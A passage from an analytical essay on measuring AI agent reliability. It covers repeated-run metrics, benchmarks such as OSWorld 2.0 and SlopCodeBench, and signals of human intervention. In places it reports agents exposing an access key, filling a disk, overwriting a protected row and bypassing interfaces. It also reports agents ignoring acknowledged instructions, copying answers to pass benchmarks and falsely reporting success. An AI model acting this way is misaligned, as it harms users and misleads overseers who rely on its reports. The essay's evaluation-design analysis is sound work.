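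The meltdown measure has a more basic flaw. It reports a meltdown when the variety of tools used in five consecutive steps exceeds 1.711 bits. Three tools can produce at most 1.585 bits, so an agent has to use at least four different tools in those five steps to exceed the threshold. An agent that lists some files, reads one, edits it and runs a test could trigger it, while an agent stuck repeating the same command never would. The paper reports that two of the strongest models melted down most often, in 19% and 13% of the longest tasks, and suggests that they attempt more ambitious strategies, but they may just have used a wider range of tools.

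*Beyond pass@1* also recommends splitting long tasks into short segments, but its calculation leaves out the need for every segment to succeed. DeepSeek V3 solved 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest. Four independent segments at 93% each would all succeed only 74% of the time, which is worse than the 80% for attempting the whole task at once. Splitting helps if someone checks each segment and can undo and repeat a failed one. With one retry per segment, the chance of completing all four rises to 98%, assuming a perfect check and independent attempts. This is a good use of pass@k in dependent work, since a retry at a checkpoint repeats only one segment instead of the whole migration.

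### Results from later models

Tests of newer models give a more mixed picture than the Princeton experiment, which found small gains. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 12%. GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, succeeded in 58% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 47%. Single-attempt success rose by about a quarter, while pass^20 roughly quadrupled. GPT-5.2 was one of the 15 models in the Princeton experiment, so on this benchmark, at least one developer has made much faster progress on repeatability since then.

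Recent models improved in different ways. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, more than any other model in the test, but it solved only 18% on all 20 attempts (its pass^20 score). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by pass^20, so a buyer who looked only at averages would have passed over one of the most dependable models.

*APIFlow-Bench* is the clearest evidence that inconsistency across runs is not a general weakness of agents. It ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. For the leading models, pass^5 (the share of tasks solved in all five runs) was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below average success. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was 26 points. The tasks are long workflows whose steps depend on each other, so this kind of work doesn't necessarily make strong agents erratic.

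*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) shows that even the strongest models can be erratic on harder work. Agents attempted each engineering task five times in unfamiliar software. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks, but in all five runs on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned them at least once on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only 9. Only about a quarter of either model's runs earned full marks, so these tasks are near the limit of what the models can do. A company would do better with Opus if it can test several attempts and keep the best, and with Astra if it needs a single attempt to be right.

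### Will higher capability make reliability measures redundant?

An agent that never fails is consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The range of possible values for pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, shows how much such agents can differ. For a given average success rate, pass^k is highest if the agent always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest, and lowest if it has the same chance of success on every task.

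| Average success | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

We can tell almost nothing about an agent's repeatability from an average accuracy of 80%, but nearly everything from an average of 99.9%. This roughly agrees with Rabanser and colleagues, who say that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that accuracy. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the previous one, although agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line.

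Recent gains in pass^20 suggest that consistency may improve faster than expected, at least on tasks within a model's ability. Higher accuracy still wouldn't make separate measures of safety redundant. An agent that completes 999 out of 1,000 migrations has the same success rate whether it stops to ask for help on the remaining one or deletes the only backup.

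## What happens when agents are tested on whole projects?

Repeated runs show whether an agent can do the same task again, but because each run starts from a clean state, they don't show how a poor decision can spoil everything that follows in a project such as the migration. Several benchmarks from 2026 reproduce this kind of dependence in work that takes people from half an hour to several days. The best agents complete between a sixth and just under half of the work, depending on the benchmark and on what counts as complete.

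### Finished projects and finished parts

Suppose the company tries two agents on ten small migrations, each with ten parts of equal weight. The first agent completes nine parts of every migration but never copies over the changes staff made during the conversion. The second completes four migrations and makes no progress on the other six.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts completed | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
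| Partial score | 90% | 40% |
| Migrations completed | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Full-completion score | 0% | 40% |

The partial score is the average share of parts that an agent gets right. The full-completion score counts a task only if every part is right. Which measure is more useful depends on what happens to the work afterward. If a specialist can copy over the missing changes in an hour, the first agent saves the company more work, especially because it always leaves out the same part. If nobody checks, the first agent delivers ten databases that look finished but lack the latest changes, while the second delivers four good ones and six obvious failures.

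### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, gives agents 108 jobs on a desktop computer with 31 imitation websites for email, banking, team chat and similar services. In one job, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide to an old reimbursement portal, matching receipts against bank charges, and recovering the employee's details from an earlier report. An email that arrives partway through changes what the agent should claim, and the agent can settle one inconsistency in the evidence only by asking the user.

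The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two people completed each task before XLANG Lab accepted it, so the tasks are possible, but this doesn't show how often ordinary office staff would succeed. Scoring depends only on the computer's final state, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Automatic checks supply about 88% of the marks, and a language model answering yes-or-no questions supplies the rest.

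At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. It therefore earned about 43% of the marks on the tasks it didn't finish, so the typical unfinished task was less than half done. Its successes were also spread unevenly across tasks. An agent that passed each checkpoint independently would need to pass about 94% of them to complete a fifth of the tasks, far more than the partial score of 54.8%.

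Partial scores hid large differences between the other models. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49.1%, or 48.9% when it could send several actions at once. Their full-completion rates were 13.0%, 13.9% and 18.2%, respectively. Counting only completed tasks also changes the cost comparison. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and Opus 4.8 about $72, or roughly $200 and $350 per completed task, excluding the cost of checking which tasks were completed.

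Completion fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The 108 tasks are spread over several bands of length, so a single success moves a band's completion rate by several percentage points, but the downward trend is clear enough. Most short tasks weren't easy for agents either. Only 11% of those that take people under half an hour met the benchmark's threshold for easy, a mean partial score above 70%. In one booking task, a pop-up drifts across the screen, and its close button has moved by the time an agent has studied the screenshot and clicked.

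Agents mostly knew how to perform the individual actions. In a purchasing task, new chat messages override earlier rules about budgets and vendors while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure intact but missed an approval sent by chat. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them made up less than 7% of the agents' activity across the models XLANG Lab examined.

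Scores have risen quickly since then. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, completing 44.3% of tasks with a partial score of 77.7%. But a second entry for the same model, with the same reasoning and tool settings, had scores of 31.4% and 68.3%. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the difference. Neither completion rate is a whole number of tasks out of 108. The first fits 43 out of 97 and the second 33 out of 105, so the two runs may have covered different sets of tasks. The improvement in completion rate over Opus 4.8 is therefore between 11 and 24 percentage points.

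OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a much higher score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, because it is a partial score from a later release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts 82 such tasks. The nearest fair comparison is in OpenAI's table, where Opus 5 scores 70.2% on the same subset, release and measure.

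Astra's partial score of 72.6% could reflect quite different completion rates, depending on how many marks it earned on tasks it didn't finish. Opus 4.8 earned 43% of the marks on its unfinished tasks, and Opus 5 earned 60% in its better entry. If Astra's share is between those two, it completed roughly a third to half of the subset.

Rankings that collect scores from several sources have these problems too. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first, at 77.9%, with Astra second. OpenAI points out that Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading, and the 77.9% presumably comes from those tests. Steel.dev, which runs a similar list, tells readers to check each row's note before comparing ranks. Epoch AI charts full completion and leaves partial scores in its data file, which is the better default when nobody will finish the work by hand.

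### Paid projects and growing codebases

The Remote Labor Index gives agents projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. It compares the agent's delivery with the freelancer's and gives no credit for one that falls short. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, so a client would still have had to reject about five in six of the best agent's deliveries. The three also had stronger harnesses than earlier models, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

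Agents' Last Exam is broader, with over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents work in real software, and graders compare the agents' output with hidden reference results. GPT-6 Astra's score is 59.3% in OpenAI's announcement but 34.2% in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*. Snorkel AI calls its figure a pass rate, while OpenAI doesn't specify in its table whether its figure includes partial credit. *RSIAgent* uses a subset of 67 tasks and reports both a pass rate and a partial-credit score. Readers therefore can't interpret a percentage on this benchmark without knowing which tasks were used and whether partial credit counted.

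Earlier work constrains later work most directly in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which gives an agent a specification for a program and then changes it several times. After each change, the agent has to extend its earlier code, so a shortcut in the first version makes the fourth harder to write. The current edition has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints and scores each checkpoint at three levels. Orlanski explains that the core level requires only the tests of the main functions to pass. The isolated level requires every test for the new checkpoint to pass, and the strict level adds the tests from earlier checkpoints.

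Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 69% of checkpoints at the core level, 32% at the isolated level and 16% at the strict level. So in about half the cases where the agent met every new requirement, something that used to work no longer did. Progress at the isolated level has been slow, from 22% for GPT-5.2 to 32% for Astra, which was released nine months later. Over the same period, the share of business tasks that OpenAI's models solved in all 20 attempts roughly quadrupled.

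| Benchmark | The agent's work | Human standard | Highest full-completion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Office jobs across several applications | Two people completed each task; median 1.6 hours | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | The freelancer's own delivery | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Professional work in real software | Expert-sourced tasks with reference results | 46.9% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
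| SlopCodeBench | Repeated extension of the agent's own code | Tests only | 16.3% of checkpoints, strict level (GPT-6 Astra) |

OpenAI also has a set of internal database migration tasks, on which Astra scores 63.9%, Fable 5.1 57.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7%. Judging by the name, this test is the closest to the company's migration. But the announcement doesn't describe the tasks or how they were marked, so the company can't tell whether Astra finished 63.9% of the migrations or whether any of them involved live billing.

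### Two research questions in six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, and gave an agent the central question of each. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far anyone can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Because AI research has no answer key, the researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions best, reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions.

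Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting processors, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The agents read the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the harness but otherwise gave no help with the engineering. Among the team's collaborators, nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

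The authors rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the tabular paper 1 out of 6. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing very hard to follow.

Both agents went wrong early, and all their later experiments were competent work on questions they had already made uninteresting. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when its first quick test showed some positive results. The tabular agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial data. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called it "a huge leap" to draw that conclusion from a few failed attempts.

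The agents could send drafts to their own AI reviewer and to three outside reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many objections that the human experts later made too. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither agent started again. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that agents that repair software or work in a terminal recover from mistakes about equally often whether or not they notice them.

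More time would probably not have helped much. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Both also ignored instructions they had acknowledged at the start. Their papers ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, which would have meant rejection without review.

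Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approach to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which might have influenced how they set up and interpreted the experiment. The agents also had to submit a paper rather than simply report failure, which may have encouraged the negative results. But the reviews weren't borderline, and the agents' own reviewer agreed with the verdict.

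A different model and harness made similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex on the tabular question, found real data, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial data. It then spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose. The team judged that it made no novel contribution.

### What an existing test suite adds

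Jarred Sumner's port of Bun in July 2026 was far larger. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and porting it meant rebuilding it in a new form without changing what it does. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days under one engineer, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Nobody can read code that fast, so most of the checking had to be automatic.

A port is unusually easy to check automatically. If an agent isn't sure what the new program should do with some input, it can run the old program and see. An existing test suite has thousands of these checks, which the agent can run after every change. A mistake on the first day then shows up as a failing test instead of becoming an assumption in the next ten days' work. The research agents learned from reviews that their papers weren't good enough, but they had nothing to show them which experiment would improve the papers.

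People had also already done a large part of the work by writing the tests. The agents took 11 days to satisfy a specification that years of development had produced, which doesn't show how long they would need to design a program like Bun. Passing the old tests doesn't establish that the new code is secure, easy to maintain, or correct where nobody had written a test. Bun is also a single success, and a port that failed after 11 days would probably have attracted much less attention.

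The conversion stages of the migration are more like the port than the research, because the company can require the new system to reproduce years of old invoices to the cent. Deciding which duplicate customers to merge is more like the research, because no old record contains the right answer.

### When a score is wrong about the work

Graders make mistakes, just as agents do. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, which contained errors. If those errors had caused correct work to fail in all 24, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on the full set. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of problems from real software projects, also found faulty tests. Graders can also accept wrong answers. In an example from XLANG Lab, the agent must find the shortest walking route, but a grader that checks only the waypoints would also accept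 a driving route.

Full-completion scoring magnifies the effect of such faults. If each checkpoint had a 1% chance of rejecting correct work, about a quarter of tasks with 27 checkpoints would be impossible to complete, although a perfect agent's partial score would fall by only one percentage point. A low completion rate on a new benchmark may therefore be partly due to faults in the benchmark, and part of any later rise may come from fixing them.

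Agents can also score well because the answer is already available. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from one coding benchmark after agents repeatedly copied fixes from newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair. Unpublished research questions avoid this problem until somebody publishes the answers, but each needs experts willing to spend days on a review.

The harness can matter as much as the model. On ARC Prize's puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves hidden reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

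Harnesses affect longer work too. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a project among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of what is done and sets the next subtask. An executor carries it out without seeing the history of earlier rounds. An auditor with read-only access then inspects the computer itself, and the manager marks the subtask as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. This prevents the manager from basing the next subtask on an executor's false report of success.

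On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix work on screen with typed commands, this arrangement raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus from 52% to 81%. Claude Code did the work in both runs. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model went from three completed tasks to nine, but that comparison is less controlled. The earlier result comes from XLANG Lab's own run, in which the model controlled the screen one action at a time, whereas the new harness also gave it a command line. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20% to 34% on a subset of 34 tasks, a difference of about five tasks.

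Even a fair test that the agent passes honestly may leave out much of what the client wanted. In 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge as it stood, because of gaps in testing, poor formatting or low general quality. In 2026, METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

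The agents in these studies were models from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human contributors, they had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. A rejected change may need only half an hour's work. But in a project that continues for months, code that passes today but is hard to read makes the next change harder, and the strict scores on SlopCodeBench reflect this. Some benchmarks now grade quality directly. Senior SWE-bench requires a solution to be correct and in good taste by a senior engineer's standards, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, at 39.3%.

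### Designing a test of dependent work

A test for the migration should preserve every change the agent makes. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, an agent that spends its cash on stock nobody buys has less to spend the following month. The migration test should likewise use one copy of the database that carries the agent's decisions from stage 1 to stage 12. Resetting the database to a correct state between stages would turn the project into twelve short tasks.

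The order of the work also has to matter. If the agent could do the stages in any order and get the same result, the test would only measure how much work it can do. The company can find out how strongly the stages depend on each other by starting some runs with a correct field map prepared by a specialist. If those runs succeed far more often than runs in which the agent makes its own map, the project is failing in the early stages. Changing a requirement partway through, as OSWorld 2.0 does, would show whether the agent revisits the decisions that the change affects.

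The agent needs to see some test results so that it can recover from mistakes, but those tests are then no longer independent evidence that its work is correct. The company could let the agent check its work against the invoices from January to June and hold back those from July to December. If the agent had adjusted its rules until the first set matched, without finding the real cause of an error, it would fail on the second. The agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to read the hidden invoices or edit the program that compares them, and a person should try to get incorrect work past the grader before any agent is tested.

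Finally, the test should record what the agent does along the way. Rahman and colleagues found irreversible damage even in a few runs that a benchmark had scored as solved, and the separate safety checks in *OSWorld 2.0* caught similar behaviour. One agent successfully published a project but exposed a secret access key in the project's files. Another saw that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see. The migration test should therefore log every deletion, every change of access rights and every write outside the two databases. A run that reproduces every invoice but deletes the backup before stage 12 should count as a failure.

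## Which signals from real use show that agents need less help?

Once the company puts its agent to work, it can track whether the agent needs less help from month to month. The best sign of improvement would be fewer interventions without an increase in errors found later, on the same kind of tasks and with the same amount of checking. No AI developer has published figures that meet all these conditions. Developers' records show clearly that people give agents more work and freedom than before, but less clearly that agents need less help.

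### Calculating the signals

Suppose the agent attempts 200 field maps in March. A person steps in during 60 of the attempts and makes the map themselves in 20 of those. The company accepts the agent's maps from the other 180 attempts, 36 of them after corrections.

| Signal | Calculation | March |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Runs in which a person corrects, stops or takes over from the agent ÷ all runs | 60/200 = 30% |
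| Takeover rate | Runs that a person finishes ÷ all runs | 20/200 = 10% |
| Rework rate | Results that a person changes before accepting them ÷ accepted results | 36/180 = 20% |
| Reversal rate | Accepted results that a person undoes within 90 days ÷ accepted results | 9/180 = 5% |
| Late error rate | Accepted results in which a person finds an error within 90 days ÷ accepted results | 18/180 = 10% |
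| Cost per accepted result | Cost of the model, review, rework and repairs ÷ accepted results that nobody reversed | $8,550/171 = $50 |
| Unattended run length | Time the agent works between one human input and the next | Median 4 minutes |

Reversals and late errors should be counted over a fixed period from the day of acceptance. Otherwise, the newest work looks best because people have had the least time to find its errors. The company should compare the March and June maps after 90 days each, even though this means waiting until September for the June figure.

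Each signal can also improve while the agent stays the same.

| Signal | If agents improve | What else could cause the change |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Falls | Reviewers look less closely, or users choose easier tasks |
| Takeover rate | Falls | Users abandon failed tasks, or somebody finishes them out of sight |
| Rework rate | Falls | Reviewers accept lower quality |
| Reversal rate | Falls | Later work builds on the result, so undoing it costs too much |
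| Late error rate | Falls | Nobody checks, or customers don't complain |
| Cost per accepted result | Falls | Model prices drop, or reviewers spend less time |
| Unattended run length | Rises | The model is slower, or users leave it alone for longer |

The reversal rate is especially misleading for interdependent work. Once the company has retired its old database, it can hardly reverse a bad field map, so the rate falls just when errors do the most damage.

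### When reviewers stop looking

If reviewers step in only when they spot an error, the intervention rate is the product of three numbers:

Intervention rate = agent's error rate × share of work checked × share of errors caught in checked work

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 maps a month and gets 10% of them wrong. Reviewers check every map and catch 80% of the errors, so they intervene on 8% of maps. After several months without a disaster, they check only one map in four, and the intervention rate falls to 2%. A better agent, with an error rate of 2.5%, would have the same intervention rate if reviewers still checked every map.

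The table uses the times from the earlier mapping example, which were ten minutes to check a map, one hour to redo it and 20 hours to repair an error that reaches billing.

| | Same agent, full review | Same agent, a quarter checked | Better agent, full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maps | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Intervention rate | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that reach billing | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Hours checking and redoing | 247 | 62 | 187 |
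| Hours repairing billing | 400 | 1,600 | 100 |
| Total hours | 647 | 1,662 | 287 |

A manager who sees only the intervention rate can't tell the last two columns apart. If the manager also counts the hours spent checking and redoing maps, the careless arrangement looks best, because the repairs happen later and another department probably pays for them. The manager may then take the low intervention rate as a reason to check even fewer maps, which lowers the rate again.

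The company can tell them apart by having a specialist check a random sample of accepted maps, which has to include maps that nobody had reason to suspect. In a sample of 200, the specialist should find about 16 bad maps in the careless case and one with the better agent, assuming that the specialist misses nothing. The check takes about 33 hours.

### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on millions of interactions with the company's models. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. It also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, but it couldn't tell which actions belonged to the same run.

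The growth in Claude Code's unattended runs, from under 25 minutes to over 45, applies only to the longest one in a thousand. The median barely changed from about 45 seconds. Even the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Because run length can change with the users and their tasks, it is weak evidence about the agent itself.

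Intervention rates are just as hard to interpret. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Interruptions therefore don't simply measure how much help an agent needs, because the same product would then seem to get worse as its users gained experience. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every action and step in when something goes wrong. They may also attempt harder tasks.

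These percentages are much higher when counted as the share of runs with an intervention, as defined above. If interruptions were independent, a rate of 5% per turn would mean at least one interruption in about 40% of ten-turn sessions, and a rate of 9% would mean at least one in about 61%. A company that switches from counting turns to counting sessions could therefore report a large change even if users interrupt as often as before.

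Many interruptions aren't caused by mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 19%, they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. A useful log would record the reason for each intervention.

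It should also record the agent's questions separately. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Answering takes a person's time, but an agent that starts guessing instead of asking has not become more independent in any useful sense.

For agents built by other companies, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may give agents more of the complex tasks. The lower figure therefore probably doesn't show that agents need less help with harder work.

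The most encouraging figures, from Anthropic's own staff, show more success with less help. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't report how many errors people found later. The two figures may also describe different work, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while interventions are averaged across sessions.

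Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, partly because METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours, while Claude Code's longest turns last about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures human working time and the second measures the agent's running time. The internal results support the conclusion better.

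### Which tasks people hand over

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on whether agents need help with long work. An AI classifier examined tasks that researchers gave to OpenAI's agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. In the six months before the September 2026 report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. Because this figure covers only successful tasks, the agents' success rate without help was less than half their overall success rate. If they succeeded at 60% of these tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help.

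It is harder to establish whether success rates are rising. OpenAI describes them as generally rising from January to July, while Ramez Naam, whose comparison with METR's trend appears above, read the chart as flat. The chart excludes every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, so it wouldn't show improvement that came mainly on those tasks.

A flat success rate can also hide progress if people delegate harder work. Suppose 80% of the tasks people give an agent are routine and 20% are hard. It needs help with 10% of the routine tasks and 60% of the hard ones, so its overall intervention rate is 20%. A year later, it needs help with only 5% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, but people trust it more, and 70% of its tasks are now hard. Its overall intervention rate has risen to 29.5%, although it has improved at both kinds of task.

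Comparing tasks of similar length, as OpenAI does, removes only some of this effect, because a four-hour task might be a routine conversion or an obscure bug. OpenAI reports that its researchers have delegated more long and high-level tasks over time. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure, but by August they were also doing much more technical support and experiment monitoring.

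METR saw how strongly people select tasks when it tried to measure whether AI makes developers faster. In its first trial, in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

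METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that in this second trial, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

At work, the same preference has the opposite effect on the figures. Developers give those promising tasks to the agent and do the unpromising ones themselves, so the agent's records overstate how well it would do on a random selection of their work. The migration company could correct for this by giving the agent a few randomly chosen field maps each month, including some that staff would normally keep, and reporting those results separately.

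### When developers rate their own agents

Anthropic tracks how its staff and its models divide the company's research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. One level lower, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. These two levels cover more than 90% of the work, and Claude does none of the research without human involvement.

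A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is large, but the index measures how people and Claude share the work, not how often Claude needs help. If a researcher stops directing Claude closely, the task could move up to "leads" even if Claude does it no better. Many tasks could also have been just below the threshold in February, so a modest improvement could have been enough to move them all across it.

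The ratings come from Anthropic's own models, which examined Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The ratings could still reveal a trend even if the 26% figure is wrong, as long as Anthropic used the same rater and the same kinds of documents throughout. Outside researchers could test the index by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

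Anthropic also reports how it monitors its own agents. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor blocked one in every 47,000 of their decisions, or roughly 21,000 of the billion that Anthropic analysed that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 to people. These rates are low, but the monitors check for dangerous behaviour, not poor research. The number sent to people may also partly reflect how many they have time to read, so it could stay the same even if the agents' behaviour changed.

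It is just as hard to tell from OpenAI's usage figures how much help its agents need. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation, and the median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the first figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends all night retrying the same failed fix adds to both working time and computing costs. The figures also don't include the number of accepted results, so they can't be used to calculate the cost of each one.

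A more telling signal, perhaps, is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less technical help. Posts in one of their main support channels have declined, apparently without moving to another channel, and one team has stopped holding support sessions. People change such habits only when they find something better, or at least faster. This is good evidence that agents help researchers, but it doesn't show how much help the agents themselves need.

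Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because few people took part and people find it hard to judge their own productivity. For example, the developers who thought they were 20% faster were actually slower.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR later had an unusual opportunity to compare Anthropic's account with the company's internal data. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers.

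Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such reports can differ greatly from the company's overall progress, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR found that people remained in control of the research and that most of the acceleration came from AI working as their assistant, so agents can speed up work a great deal while still needing supervision.

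When companies report on themselves, their errors don't always flatter them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, in METR's judgement, Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how fast its development was accelerating. But outsiders can't check much of METR's analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

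### Help that users don't see

An agent can also appear to need less help because someone other than the user is helping it. Meta's personal agent, Muse, phones American businesses to book appointments, check stock and get quotes. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes internal Meta posts, seen by Reuters, about a "human concierge" that Meta tested on half of its employees. When Muse couldn't complete a call, it could hand the request to a trained contractor, who phoned the business instead.

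A Meta vice-president reported that the human contractors succeeded on 95% to 98% of their calls, and that calls made only by AI succeeded less often. Suppose Muse completes 70% of calls alone and the contractors complete 96% of the rest. Users would then see almost 99% of their requests succeed, and would have to step in on about 1 in 80 requests instead of 3 in 10. Their intervention rate would fall this much even if Muse had become no better at making phone calls.

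Some of Muse's failures also have little to do with its abilities. One employee reported that an insurance company kept hanging up after recognising that the caller was an AI. If businesses become more willing to talk to AI callers, Muse's takeover rate will fall without any change to the model.
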